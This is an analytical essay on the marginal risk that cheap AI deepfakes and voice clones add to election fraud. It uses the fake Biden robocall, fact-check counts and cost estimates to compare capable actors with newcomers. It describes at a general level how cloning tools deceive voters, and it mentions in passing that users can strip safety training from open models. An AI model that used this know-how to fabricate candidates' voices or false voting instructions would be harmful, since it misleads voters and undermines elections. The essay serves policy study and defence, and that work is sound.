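# Cheaper deepfakes and election fraud: the added risk when capable actors already have the tools

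## Synthetic media, election fraud and the idea of added risk

Synthetic media is video, audio or images that generative AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. News organisations were warning about deepfakes in politics by 2018, when making a convincing one still took expertise and specialised hardware. Making one now takes very little of either. How much harm to elections does that change add, given that governments, parties and other well-funded groups could already fabricate convincing material?

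In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). But the call was a fixed recording, and Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that a hired voice impersonator would have done about as well. A national party or a foreign intelligence service could have hired one. If the people with the most money and the strongest motives never needed the one-dollar clone, its low price matters mainly for other people, and the added risk depends on who they are and what they can do with it.

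A capable actor is a state, party, campaign or firm that could pay for convincing fakes before they became cheap. A newcomer is a person or small group that could not afford them until prices fell.

### How the tools work

A voice cloner turns text into speech, as an ordinary speech synthesiser does, but uses a short recording to imitate a particular speaker instead of using a stock voice. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical design. The software represents speech as a sequence of numbered sound units, with 12.5 or 25 steps per second. A model trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages takes in the text and predicts these units one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. A separate network converts the recording into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker's voice, and those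 numbers steer the predictions. A decoder then turns the units into audible sound. Three seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice, and the Qwen team has released the models for anyone to download.

Cloned voices fool many listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people with the commercial service behind the Biden call. Listeners who heard a real clip and a cloned one back to back took them for the same speaker about 80% of the time. Other listeners, asked whether a single clip was real or AI-generated, were right for 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. The clips were mostly a few seconds long and the speakers were strangers. People did better with longer clips, and a president's voice is more familiar, so the figures may not carry over directly to politics.

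Most video generators are diffusion models. In training, software mixes real clips with varying amounts of random noise, and a network learns to estimate the direction back to the clean clip. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and moves step by step towards a realistic video, guided at each step by a written description. These systems are slow because they usually process the whole sequence at once instead of frame by frame, but MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes a faster method. To show a particular person, the model also needs a picture of them. *OmniCustom* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes one photograph, one voice clip and a text prompt containing the words to be spoken, and produces a talking video with matching face and voice. It doesn't need retraining for each new person.

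Photographs and voice recordings of political candidates are easy to find. Going from silent or generic video to video with a particular person's voice also takes little engineering. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a generator of video and sound that learned to copy a voice from a short recording after its developers added one small layer and trained it fairly briefly. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that consumer hardware can now animate a face from a single image and clone a voice in real time.

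Deceiving voters requires none of this. A cheap fake is deceptive media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing, relabelling or staging footage. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a clip of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi in which an editor cut out the word "not", so that Gandhi seemed to predict victory for the other side. (Some writers use "deepfake" for all synthetic media, and now and then for edits of this sort too. The distinction matters here because cheap fakes are a large part of what people could do anyway.)

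A clip also has to reach people, through accounts, advertising, influencers, calls or news coverage. Generative AI has reduced the money, time, skill and people needed to produce content far more than those needed to distribute it. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, of $137 million spent on 220 AI-generated ads in the American midterm campaigns up to 11 October 2026. That is an average of over $600,000 an ad, and presumably nearly all of it went on airtime. Distribution also takes up much of the effort in an influence operation, which is an organised and usually covert attempt to shape opinion or behaviour in a target population.

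### Four kinds of electoral deception

Fakes can damage an election in different ways, and a tool that helps a great deal with one may hardly help with another.

- False instructions about voting: the fake Biden told New Hampshire Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", in the wording that PolitiFact recorded.
- Fabricated words or acts of a candidate: a 2026 ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas used AI to show the opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon.
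- Fabricated evidence of a rigged count: during Nigeria's elections of February 2023 an AI-manipulated recording implicated a presidential candidate in a plan to manipulate ballots, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site for reporters.
- Impersonation of officials: a caller with the cloned voice of a county clerk tells voters that their polling place has moved.

The clerk is invented. The closest parallel in the New Hampshire case is that caller ID showed the calls as coming from a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was not an election official. Faking caller ID doesn't require AI.

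The categories overlap. The Biden call, for example, attributed false words to a candidate in order to give voters false instructions. But the categories do different kinds of damage, which CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes. False information about dates, eligibility or safety at the polls confuses people and keeps them at home. False claims of a stolen election erode confidence in the result and can incite threats or violence, even if nobody's vote changes. Any single measure of "election harm" has to combine these effects, and there is no agreed way to do that.

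Not all synthetic media in a campaign belongs on the list, either. One of the 2026 ads that Solender describes has an AI-generated Tooth Fairy complaining about the cost of living in New York, which deceives nobody. In another, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania says that AI made the ad, then makes confessions the real Shapiro never made. It is debatable whether that ad misleads viewers.

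In a broad sense, election fraud includes deceiving voters about candidates, about how to vote or about the count. Lawyers usually mean something narrower, which is tampering with votes, for example by stuffing ballot boxes or altering the tally. The broad sense suits a question about harm, since a voter who stays home because of a fake call loses a vote just as surely as one whose ballot goes missing. The law treats the two quite differently, though, and much of what the broad sense covers is legal in many places. New Hampshire prosecutors did charge Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden call, with voter suppression, which carries three and a half to seven years in prison, and impersonating a candidate, which carries up to one year (Fortune, 2024). Kramer admitted to creating the call, but a jury acquitted him on every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political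 operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The federal telecoms regulator had already fined him $6 million.

### Marginal risk

The idea that ties these pieces together is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the technology − expected harm without it

"Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. The baseline is the situation without the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea of added risk into the debate over open models, which are large general-purpose AI systems whose weights (internal parameters) anyone can download. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk such models add to what closed models, web search and older software already made possible.

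The total harm from faked footage can be far greater than the harm a new tool adds. In a hypothetical large country, two rich parties and a hostile neighbour have for years paid editors and actors to fabricate footage that misleads 100,000 voters at every election. Then a cheap generator comes out. The parties and the neighbour replace the editors and actors with it, a few hobbyists start making fakes too, and at the next election the fakes mislead 100,200 voters. Total harm is very high, but the marginal harm of the generator is 200 more misled voters.

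The second is a city election that no rich party cares about. Nobody has faked anything there, because the people with a grudge lacked the skill and the money. With the generator, one of them clones the city clerk's voice and sends a call saying that the vote is postponed, and 3,000 people stay at home. That is about 3% of the country's total, but the generator added all 3,000, fifteen times the 200 it added in the country.

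Someone who looked only at totals would try to keep the generator out of the country. This would spare 200 people, but the other 100,000 would still be harmed. The marginal risk from a tool can be low even when the overall situation is dreadful. It means only that removing this particular tool would not fix the situation.

The added risk also depends on the baseline. If ten similar generators are already on sale when the city votes, an eleventh adds almost nothing. Every release after the first can look harmless when compared with the one before it, even though the releases together raised the number of people misled in the city from zero to 3,000.

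A new tool can add considerable risk even when people could already do the same harm without it. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws to be low, as of early 2024, because attackers had long used automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models let people with no skill make them, of anyone they chose, on an ordinary laptop or phone. The marginal risk of election deepfakes looks low when a capable actor makes them, as with software flaws, but could be considerable when a newcomer does, as with the images.

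Some of the added harm occurs without any fake, so a count of known deepfakes would miss it. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. The Journalist's Resource reports that in April 2023 an Indian politician dismissed as AI-generated recordings of himself criticising members of his own party, though a forensic analysis suggested that at least one was authentic. Cheaper tools plausibly make the excuse more believable, since anyone with a laptop, and not only a state with a studio, could have made the supposed fake.

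### Decisions that depend on the answer

The question of added risk is most pressing for a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the net added risk as minimal if a model merely reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It warns that a comparison made on release day is not enough, since users can remove safety training later. It also warns that most evaluations still skip the systematic comparison with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. They add that even a complete analysis would not be enough to decide a release, because it leaves out the benefits.

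The closest precedent for safeguards comes from biology, where researchers run uplift studies to compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. In 2025 several developers added filters to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also describes an unresolved dispute over whether AI mainly helps experts or beginners. The value of a safeguard on voice cloning depends on the same question. A service that refuses to clone politicians' voices may well stop a newcomer, but it will hardly hinder a party that can hire an impersonator or run an open model on its own computers.

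Legislators have mostly acted without settling this question. According to Solender, as of October 2026 four American states prohibited certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some form of disclosure, while no federal law dealt specifically with AI-generated political ads. These rules single out the technology. If most of the harm comes from capable actors who would otherwise have used an editor or a performer, a law against deceiving voters by any means would reach more of it, and a law confined to AI would not cover the Gandhi clip. If newcomers do most of the added damage, singling out the technology makes more sense, provided that authorities can find them.

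## Setting up the comparison: which actor, which fraud, against what baseline

Marginal risk is the risk of election fraud with cheaper deepfakes minus the risk that already existed, and both depend on who makes a fake and what that person would have done otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to specify these conditions. They adapted threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how, into six steps for judging the misuse of open models. The steps work just as well for judging the effect of a fall in price.

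Suppose that on the Sunday before a Tuesday election for governor, a 40-second video appears online in which the leading candidate seems to promise a donor that she will close the state's rural hospitals, though she never said anything like that.

### Six steps for one fake clip

An analyst first identifies the threat by naming the actor, the actor's resources and how the clip would do damage. Kapoor and colleagues ask for this because a lone individual and a state-backed group use different methods. Here the maker could be the rival party's campaign, a foreign intelligence service, or an aggrieved resident with a laptop. The campaign can pay for advertising but has a reputation to protect. The intelligence service has money and patience but needs to hide its involvement. The resident has no money or audience, and may not worry much about the police. The analyst has to take each of these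 three cases through the remaining steps.

The existing risk is what the same actor would have done without cheap tools. The campaign or the intelligence service could have cut a real speech, as the editor of the Gandhi clip did, or hired an impersonator and passed the recording off as a leak. The resident had fewer options, but still had some. Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's strategic communications centre, gives American examples that needed almost no skill. People altered the speed of videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her look drunk. Others circulated a photograph of a Somali woman, taken four years before Congresswoman Ilhan Omar was born, with a caption that identified the woman as Omar. The baseline for a newcomer is therefore whatever damage a crude fake about the hospitals would have done.

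Then the analyst lists the existing defences. The candidate can deny the story on television within the hour, and reporters can ring the donor. Platforms can label the clip or take it down, and the law may deter whoever made it. Most of these defences work as well against a deepfake as against an actor in a wig. The clip's timing weakens the slower ones, since a forensic analysis or a court order could easily take longer than two days.

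Only now does the analyst look for evidence of marginal risk. Would the deepfake mislead more voters than the cut speech, the impersonator or the crude post, once the candidate and the press had responded? There is at least one reason to think so. A cut speech has an original, and a reporter who finds it can show viewers the missing words, whereas a wholly generated scene has no original to find. Good evidence would be an experiment that showed the deepfake and a crude version of the same lie to different groups of voters, or a survey of real cases. (Kapoor and Narayanan later asked of 78 real election deepfakes whether their makers had needed AI.)

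The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Platforms could slow the sharing of unverified clips in the last days of a campaign. Companies that sell generators could make them refuse to depict candidates, if the refusals hold up under testing. AI can also help to spot fakes. How well a defense works again depends on the actor, since a refusal might stop the resident but would barely delay the intelligence service.

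Last, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions, which for the hospital clip include how close the race is. If the clip keeps 2,000 of the candidate's supporters at home, she loses a race she would have won by 1,500 votes, but not one she would have won by 50,000.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to earlier research, including a 2023 study by Musser on how language models could cut the cost of propaganda. The study covered text, but the gaps they found would matter for video too. Musser described the threat clearly and stated the assumptions. On existing risk, Musser gave examples of Chinese and Russian operations and counted their posts, but did not examine whether the posts had influenced anyone. Musser also mentioned social media companies' defences without assessing how well they worked. The study showed that content would become cheaper, but not that propagandists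 wanted more of it, that more would have any effect, or that it would get past moderators. It also left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake profiles, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger than the cost of content.

If an analysis of the hospital clip had the same gaps, it would establish only that the resident can now afford the video. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that risk has gone up. They acknowledge that their framework has a gap too, because it covers known kinds of misuse and can't account for harms nobody has thought of yet.

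### Substitution, expansion and entry

A fall in the price of deepfakes can change the amount of harm in three ways. Capable actors may swap an old method for a cheaper one (substitution), they may release more fakes (expansion), and newcomers may start making fakes (entry).

Suppose capable actors released N₀ fakes per election before the fall in price and N₁ after it, and that the average harm per fake was h₀ before and h₁ after. Newcomers add M fakes, each of which does harm g beyond whatever crude fake its maker would have produced anyway. Then:

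added harm = N₀(h₁ − h₀) + (N₁ − N₀)h₁ + Mg

The three terms are substitution, expansion and entry, in that order. Suppose a party used to release 10 fakes, each of which misled 5,000 voters. After the price falls, it releases 14 that are just as effective, and newcomers release three that mislead an extra 1,000 voters each. Substitution adds nothing, because h₁ equals h₀. Expansion adds 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 misled voters and entry adds 3,000, so the total rises from 50,000 to 73,000.

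The argument that capable actors "already have it" is reasonable for the first term. A party that could hire an impersonator gains little from a voice clone, so h₁ is close to h₀ and the original 10 fakes add almost nothing. But the argument doesn't cover how many more fakes the party will make or how many newcomers will join in.

Even the first term need not be exactly zero. A hired editor or performer is a potential witness, and the man who cloned Biden's voice told NBC News who had paid him. A campaign worker who makes a clip alone avoids that risk. Speed may also matter, since an actor who can produce a fake in minutes can respond to that day's news. On the other hand, an actor may accept worse quality for a lower price, in which case h₁ falls and substitution reduces harm.

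Whether cheaper deepfakes lead capable actors to attempt more fraud depends on whether production costs were holding them back. There is some evidence that costs were not the obstacle. According to Steptoe's *AI Tech Evolution Poses Rising Business and Political Risks*, a law firm briefing, American intelligence officials told journalists that China and Iran had made deepfake audio and video for the 2020 election but never released it. If so, something other than production costs stopped both states. They may have feared exposure or doubted that the fakes would work. The account is second-hand and doesn't explain why the fakes were withheld, so it is weak evidence.

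The sharpest disagreement is over the entry of new actors. In July 2024 the NTIA, the American government's adviser on telecoms and internet policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report on whether to restrict open models. It tied the main disinformation risk to low barriers to entry for large numbers of individuals, together with coordinated operations that produce and distribute content at scale. It also recorded the objection that the cost of creating disinformation doesn't limit a campaign. If distribution is the limit, extra fakes matter mainly when their volume overwhelms platform moderators, and the NTIA found researchers sceptical that this would happen.

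The balance between the three terms also depends on the kind of fraud. Capable actors care about who becomes governor, so substitution and expansion could easily outweigh entry for the hospital clip. Few of them care about a city council seat, so entry could be nearly all of the added harm from a call that uses a county clerk's cloned voice to send voters to the wrong polling place. "They already have it" would then be true of people who were never going to make the call. The balance is harder to judge for fabricated evidence of a rigged count, because hostile states and angry supporters of the losing side both have an obvious motive.

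### Three baselines

So far the comparison has been with a world without cheap generators. An analyst could also compare a new tool with last year's AI, or with the rival tools already on sale. Suppose, in the same example, that a company releases a new video generator in September and fakes then mislead 73,000 of the state's voters. The figure would have been 50,000 without any AI, 68,000 with last year's tools, and 72,000 with this autumn's rival tools. The added harm is therefore 23,000, 5,000 or 1,000 misled voters, depending on the baseline.

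All three figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A legislature considering a law on election deepfakes in general needs the first. An election office that wants to know how much more trouble to expect than last year needs the second. The developer needs the third, because withholding the generator would spare only 1,000 people. The right baseline for measuring what cheap fakes add, beyond what capable actors could already do, is a world where convincing fakes stayed expensive. That is close to the no-AI baseline, as long as the baseline includes everything money could buy, such as editors, impersonators and the custom-built deepfakes of the late 2010s. Last year's AI is a poor baseline here because newcomers already had cheap tools.

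The NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it was greater than each of three baselines: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and the risk from open models already in circulation. This is a demanding test. The fake Biden call fails the first comparison because its maker used a commercial closed service. Excluding the call makes sense when deciding whether to restrict open models, but it doesn't show that cheap voice cloning added no risk.

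The report is somewhat unclear about political deepfakes. It states that open models had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, but also that current ones might not substantially increase that risk, given what closed models could do. Its scope adds to the uncertainty, because the executive order behind it concerned models with at least 10 billion parameters, and most open models that could produce political deepfakes were smaller. The NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and not restrict them for the time being. It conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model's release.

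More recent proposals for developers make the same kind of comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them would need standardised tests, and one well below them only a lighter check. This is convenient for developers, but the baseline changes as closed models improve. A voice cloner that needed outside audits one year might need only a light check two years later, though it would be just as useful to someone impersonating a county clerk.

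Critics have a more general form of this worry, which is that small added risks slowly build up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If every new tool raises the expected harm by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the harm is 2.65 times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning about open models.

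An example from biology shows how comparing a new model only with its rivals can mislead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tested it on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well, so it added little compared with its rivals. But the best models on the test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Comparing one model with the next would not have shown that the whole field had come close to expert level.

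The 2025 report's answer is to set a tolerable level of risk first, then measure every release against both that level and earlier releases. Suppose regulators decide that harm may not exceed one and a half times its original level. If each release raises harm by 5% over the one before, the first eight pass and the ninth does not, even though its percentage increase is the same as the others'. The NTIA similarly warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

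A fixed limit is harder to apply to elections than to laboratory tests because there is no agreed unit for election harm. Blocking a new tool also leaves the earlier ones in use, so it may do very little for voters. The most workable approach is probably to make two comparisons. Comparing a release with rival tools shows what withholding it would achieve. Comparing current risk with the risk in a fixed year shows how much the whole series of releases has added, and so how much it is worth spending on defences. Neither figure is well established. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes even the amount of risk that open models add beyond closed ones as still unclear.

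### A forecast from 2020

Tim Hwang, who had earlier led Google's public policy work on AI, in effect predicted early on that newcomers would not pose the main threat. In the NATO paper and a later assessment for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, he distinguished mass-market deepfakes from tailored ones. He expected crude fakes to become easier to make, but thought detection could keep them "largely at bay". He expected the greater threat over time to come from tailored deepfakes made by technically sophisticated actors.

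The reasoning was that a detector trains on real footage and the output of particular generators, and learns to recognize the traces each generator leaves. A popular app puts many examples online, so researchers can train a detector on them. A state that builds its own model and publishes nothing gives researchers no examples, and it can hold its fake back until a crucial moment. Hwang also expected such actors to be limited by the need to avoid attribution, find enough footage of the target and spend time training a model. In 2020 many of them did better with cheap fakes, which were effective and cost less.

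Little happened in the first few years to contradict this. Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) quotes the RAND Corporation's judgement that the potential for havoc was "yet to be realized" after the 2020 American election. But Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disagreed with both Hwang and Keir Giles, a Russia specialist who thought people had heard too much about deepfakes to fall for one. Giles's reason now looks weaker, at least for audio, since cloned voices still fooled many listeners in the 2025 tests by Barrington and colleagues.

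Hwang's confidence in detection now looks doubtful too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which detection tools performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. This isn't conclusive, because Hwang's claim was specifically about fakes from widely used tools. But Hwang acknowledged that detectors fail on generators they weren't trained on, and when popular generators change every few months, even their output is new to detectors for a while.

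The prediction about sophisticated actors has less support so far. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed known influence operations for Graphika, a firm that investigates them. Several of the operations were linked to the Russian and Chinese states. Most had used off-the-shelf AI tools to produce large amounts of poor material, and few real users engaged with it. In the formula, N₁ rose while h₁ stayed low or even fell. However, investigators can review only the operations they have caught, which would not include a tailored fake that a state is holding in reserve. Still, a fake has to reach many voters to affect an election, and at that point somebody would probably challenge it.

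The line between the two categories has changed most since 2020. A tailored deepfake used to require a custom model and plenty of footage. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* notes that realistic fakes now need considerably less data, computing power and money, and mass-market tools can now depict almost anyone. Two of the limits Hwang expected, footage and training time, have largely disappeared. The need to avoid attribution remains, and it constrains a government or a party more than it constrains a resident with a grievance.

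## What a fake costs with and without AI

In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive. For the cases with deceptive intent, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

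Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, half of the total. The most common innocent use was campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI for this in 22 cases, apparently just to improve their campaign material in 19 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that an AI clone of his voice read to voters. The 39 cases also include chatbots' wrong answers, since nobody had meant to mislead. But a voter who gets the wrong election date from a chatbot is still misled, so the 39 cases were not all harmless.

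Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. They belong to the deceptive half but have little to do with elections. Of the other 74 cases, 35 (47%) were deceptive and 39 (53%) were not. An early version of the essay said that most AI use was not deceptive, but the essay was later corrected because this is true only if the scams are left out.

Kapoor and Narayanan judged that a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor could have produced something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases for no more than a few hundred dollars. Even at $500 each, all 39 would have cost less than $20,000. They also found that WIRED had wrongly listed one video in the database as AI when it featured a hired stage actor.

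One of the two worked examples is a set of images that Donald Trump shared during the 2024 campaign, implying that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Several were AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Another showed Swift in front of an American flag, with a caption urging people to vote for Trump, and it is unclear whether its maker used AI or ordinary editing software. Two were genuine photographs of a Trump supporter who is also a Swift fan. Without AI, someone could have used Photoshop to add an endorsement to an existing picture of Swift. A campaign could have obtained pictures of fans by giving out T-shirts at a rally or looking for Swift fans in the crowd. Thirty shirts at $10 each would cost $300.

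The estimate seems fair for Trump's campaign, which was holding rallies anyway. A supporter at home with a laptop had no rally to use, so their realistic alternative was the edited picture of Swift. The T-shirt photographs would also have shown real people who had agreed to wear the shirts, which is a milder deception than inventing a crowd.

### How common each kind of fake is

In 2024, most people who wanted to deceive voters had not switched to AI, which suggests that it was not much better value than older methods. Kapoor and Narayanan cite counts in which cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the American election, about ten times as common in the files of one Indian fact-checker, and more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh.

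The American figure is based on a database of viral falsehoods. The News Literacy Project's final tally, *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, found that AI played a part in only 6% of 941 examples. An earlier tally in *Track the trends* found 45 out of 672, or 7%, so the share did not rise as the vote approached. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was to make a false claim without any evidence.

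Old footage was more common than AI fakes in India. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, analysed 258 election fact-checks that the Indian organisation BOOM published between March and May 2024. Of these, 111 concerned old or unrelated pictures and videos passed off as new, and 53 concerned cropped or otherwise edited material. Only 12 involved AI, and nine of those were voice clones. Together, the first two groups outnumbered the AI fakes by almost 14 to one. Putting a new caption on an old clip costs nothing, so the non-AI price of many of these fakes was zero rather than a few hundred dollars.

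The balance has since shifted. The table compares election counts from 2024 with later ones. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) studied Bangladesh's January 2024 election, and *2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso) covers the next one, in February 2026. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) covers the state election in Bihar.

| Election | False items | Items with AI | AI share | Source |
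|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 941 | about 56 | 6% | News Literacy Project |
| India, 2024 | 258 | 12 | 5% | Jacob |
| Bihar, India, 2025 | 77 | at least 9 | 12% | Chowdhury |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 157 | 3 | 2% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Bangladesh, 2026 | 528 | about 63 | 12% | Raso |

In Bangladesh, falsehoods made without AI outnumbered those made with it by about 51 to one in 2024 and by about seven to one in 2026. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the first drew on four fact-checking organisations and the second on nine. The main opposition party also boycotted the 2024 election, which Rahman and colleagues think left little reason to spread disinformation. The Indian figures are more convincing because both come from BOOM. AI fakes were also becoming more frequent before the Philippine midterms of 2025, but simpler manipulations remained more widespread,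 according to VERA Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*.

AI makes up a larger share of fact-checks when the counts include topics other than elections. It accounted for 20.5% of all BOOM's fact-checks in 2025, up from 8.35% the year before. In the European Union and Norway, the share reached a record 16% in December 2025, according to *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), a monthly brief from EDMO's network of fact-checkers. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that the share then fell but was back at 15% in June 2026, probably because of a trend for fake videos of football fans. Much of the growth in India also had little to do with voting. Of BOOM's 219 AI items in 2025, 78 were mass-produced filler, such as fakes of celebrities at a religious festival they never attended. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of them military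 leaders, and much of this material followed the fighting with Pakistan that May.

It is harder to tell whether the AI items added to older kinds of fake or replaced them. BOOM's AI fact-checks doubled between 2024 and 2025, while its other fact-checks fell from roughly 1,190 to 848. This looks like substitution, but a newsroom can check only so many claims, and investigating more AI fakes may have left less time for older kinds. The total rose in Bangladesh, where Raso, in *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines*, counted 4,131 separate falsehoods in 2025, 964 more than in 2024. AI was involved in 417 of them. Even if none of those 417 would have existed without AI, more than half of the increase must have had some other cause.

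### Prices from 2018 to 2026

People worried about cheap fakes long before AI. In 1912, after photo retouching had become common, a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it never passed the Senate.

The next table shows what it took to make a short fake at different dates, beside a way to get a similar result without AI. The non-AI prices extend Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 estimate to the other years, which seems reasonable for an afternoon's work by an editor or performer.

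| Date | Fake | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A politician speaking on video | Expertise and specialised hardware | An editor or a lookalike, up to a few hundred dollars |
| 2020 | A video tailored to one target | A custom model, plenty of footage and time for training | Slowed or relabelled footage, almost free |
| January 2024 | A politician's voice in a recorded call | $1 and less than 20 minutes | An impersonator, up to a few hundred dollars |
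| Spring 2024 | A politician speaking Hindi on video | Significant investment and a dedicated team | Cut or dubbed footage, up to a few hundred dollars |
| 2025 | An invented voter in a street interview | A commercial video generator | A friend and a phone camera, almost free |
| 2026 | Almost anyone's voice | Three seconds of speech and a free model | An impersonator, up to a few hundred dollars |
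| 2026 | Almost anyone speaking on video | One photograph, one voice clip and a script | An editor or a lookalike, up to a few hundred dollars |

The table has an exact price only for the New Hampshire call of January 2024, so it is more useful for judging who could make a fake than how much a minute of one cost. A service's price per minute would also understate the cost, because makers throw away failed attempts. If a video service charged $10 a minute and only one attempt in five looked right, a usable minute would cost $50. For a free model, the cost is mostly the computer and the user's time.

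The Hindi entry comes from Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, whom Jacob cites. Vatsa said that most deepfake research had focused on English, so few people could afford convincing fakes in Hindi or other Indian languages. Prices therefore did not fall for every electorate at the same time. A year later, they had clearly fallen in Bangladesh. Toma's *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns* describes party supporters who used Google's Veo 3 to make street interviews with voters who did not exist. In one, a woman on her way home from the market, apparently a Hindu, says she will vote for the country's main Islamist party.

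These falls in price save a capable actor much less than they seem to. Suppose a convincing deepfake of a politician's voice cost $10,000 in 2018 and costs $1 now. In 2018 a party would have hired an impersonator for, say, $300, so it now saves $299 on each fake, not $9,999. However expensive deepfakes used to be, the saving can't exceed the price of the cheapest alternative that works as well. Deepfakes save nothing on a lie that needs only an old clip and a new caption.

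AI can save more money on polished material. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, Republican strategists said AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, which can cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

### Hidden cases and untested substitutes

The audit covers only fakes that somebody noticed and reported. When Kapoor and Narayanan published it in their newsletter, a reader who claimed to be a WIRED contributor objected that they had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a very small sample. They had already acknowledged that the database might have many gaps, but noted that other lists were about the same size. The German Marshall Fund's list had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023.

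There are signs that such lists miss a great deal. Rahman and colleagues mention fake recordings of politicians' phone calls that circulated on Facebook before Bangladesh's 2024 election. Fact-checkers did not take them up because they never went viral, so the recordings are missing from the count. In India, Vatsa's department ran a deepfake detector and processed 800 to 1,000 deepfakes in three months around the 2024 election, while BOOM published 12 fact-checks of AI material. Some of the department's clips may have been duplicates or had nothing to do with politics. Still, the gap is large. (Vatsa had expected 50,000 to 100,000, so even the larger number was a disappointment to anyone predicting a flood.)

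Detection has probably become harder since then. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves. The News Literacy Project expects that visual flaws may no longer be a reliable sign of AI. If fact-checkers miss more of the good fakes than they used to, the true AI share in 2025 and 2026 is higher than the published one.

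But missing cases undermine the audit's conclusion about price only if they were harder to reproduce without AI than the known ones. A local smear that reached 200 people was probably as easy to reproduce that way as the Swift images. The most convincing fakes are the worrying cases, because they are the most likely to go unnoticed and the hardest for an editor or an impersonator to match.

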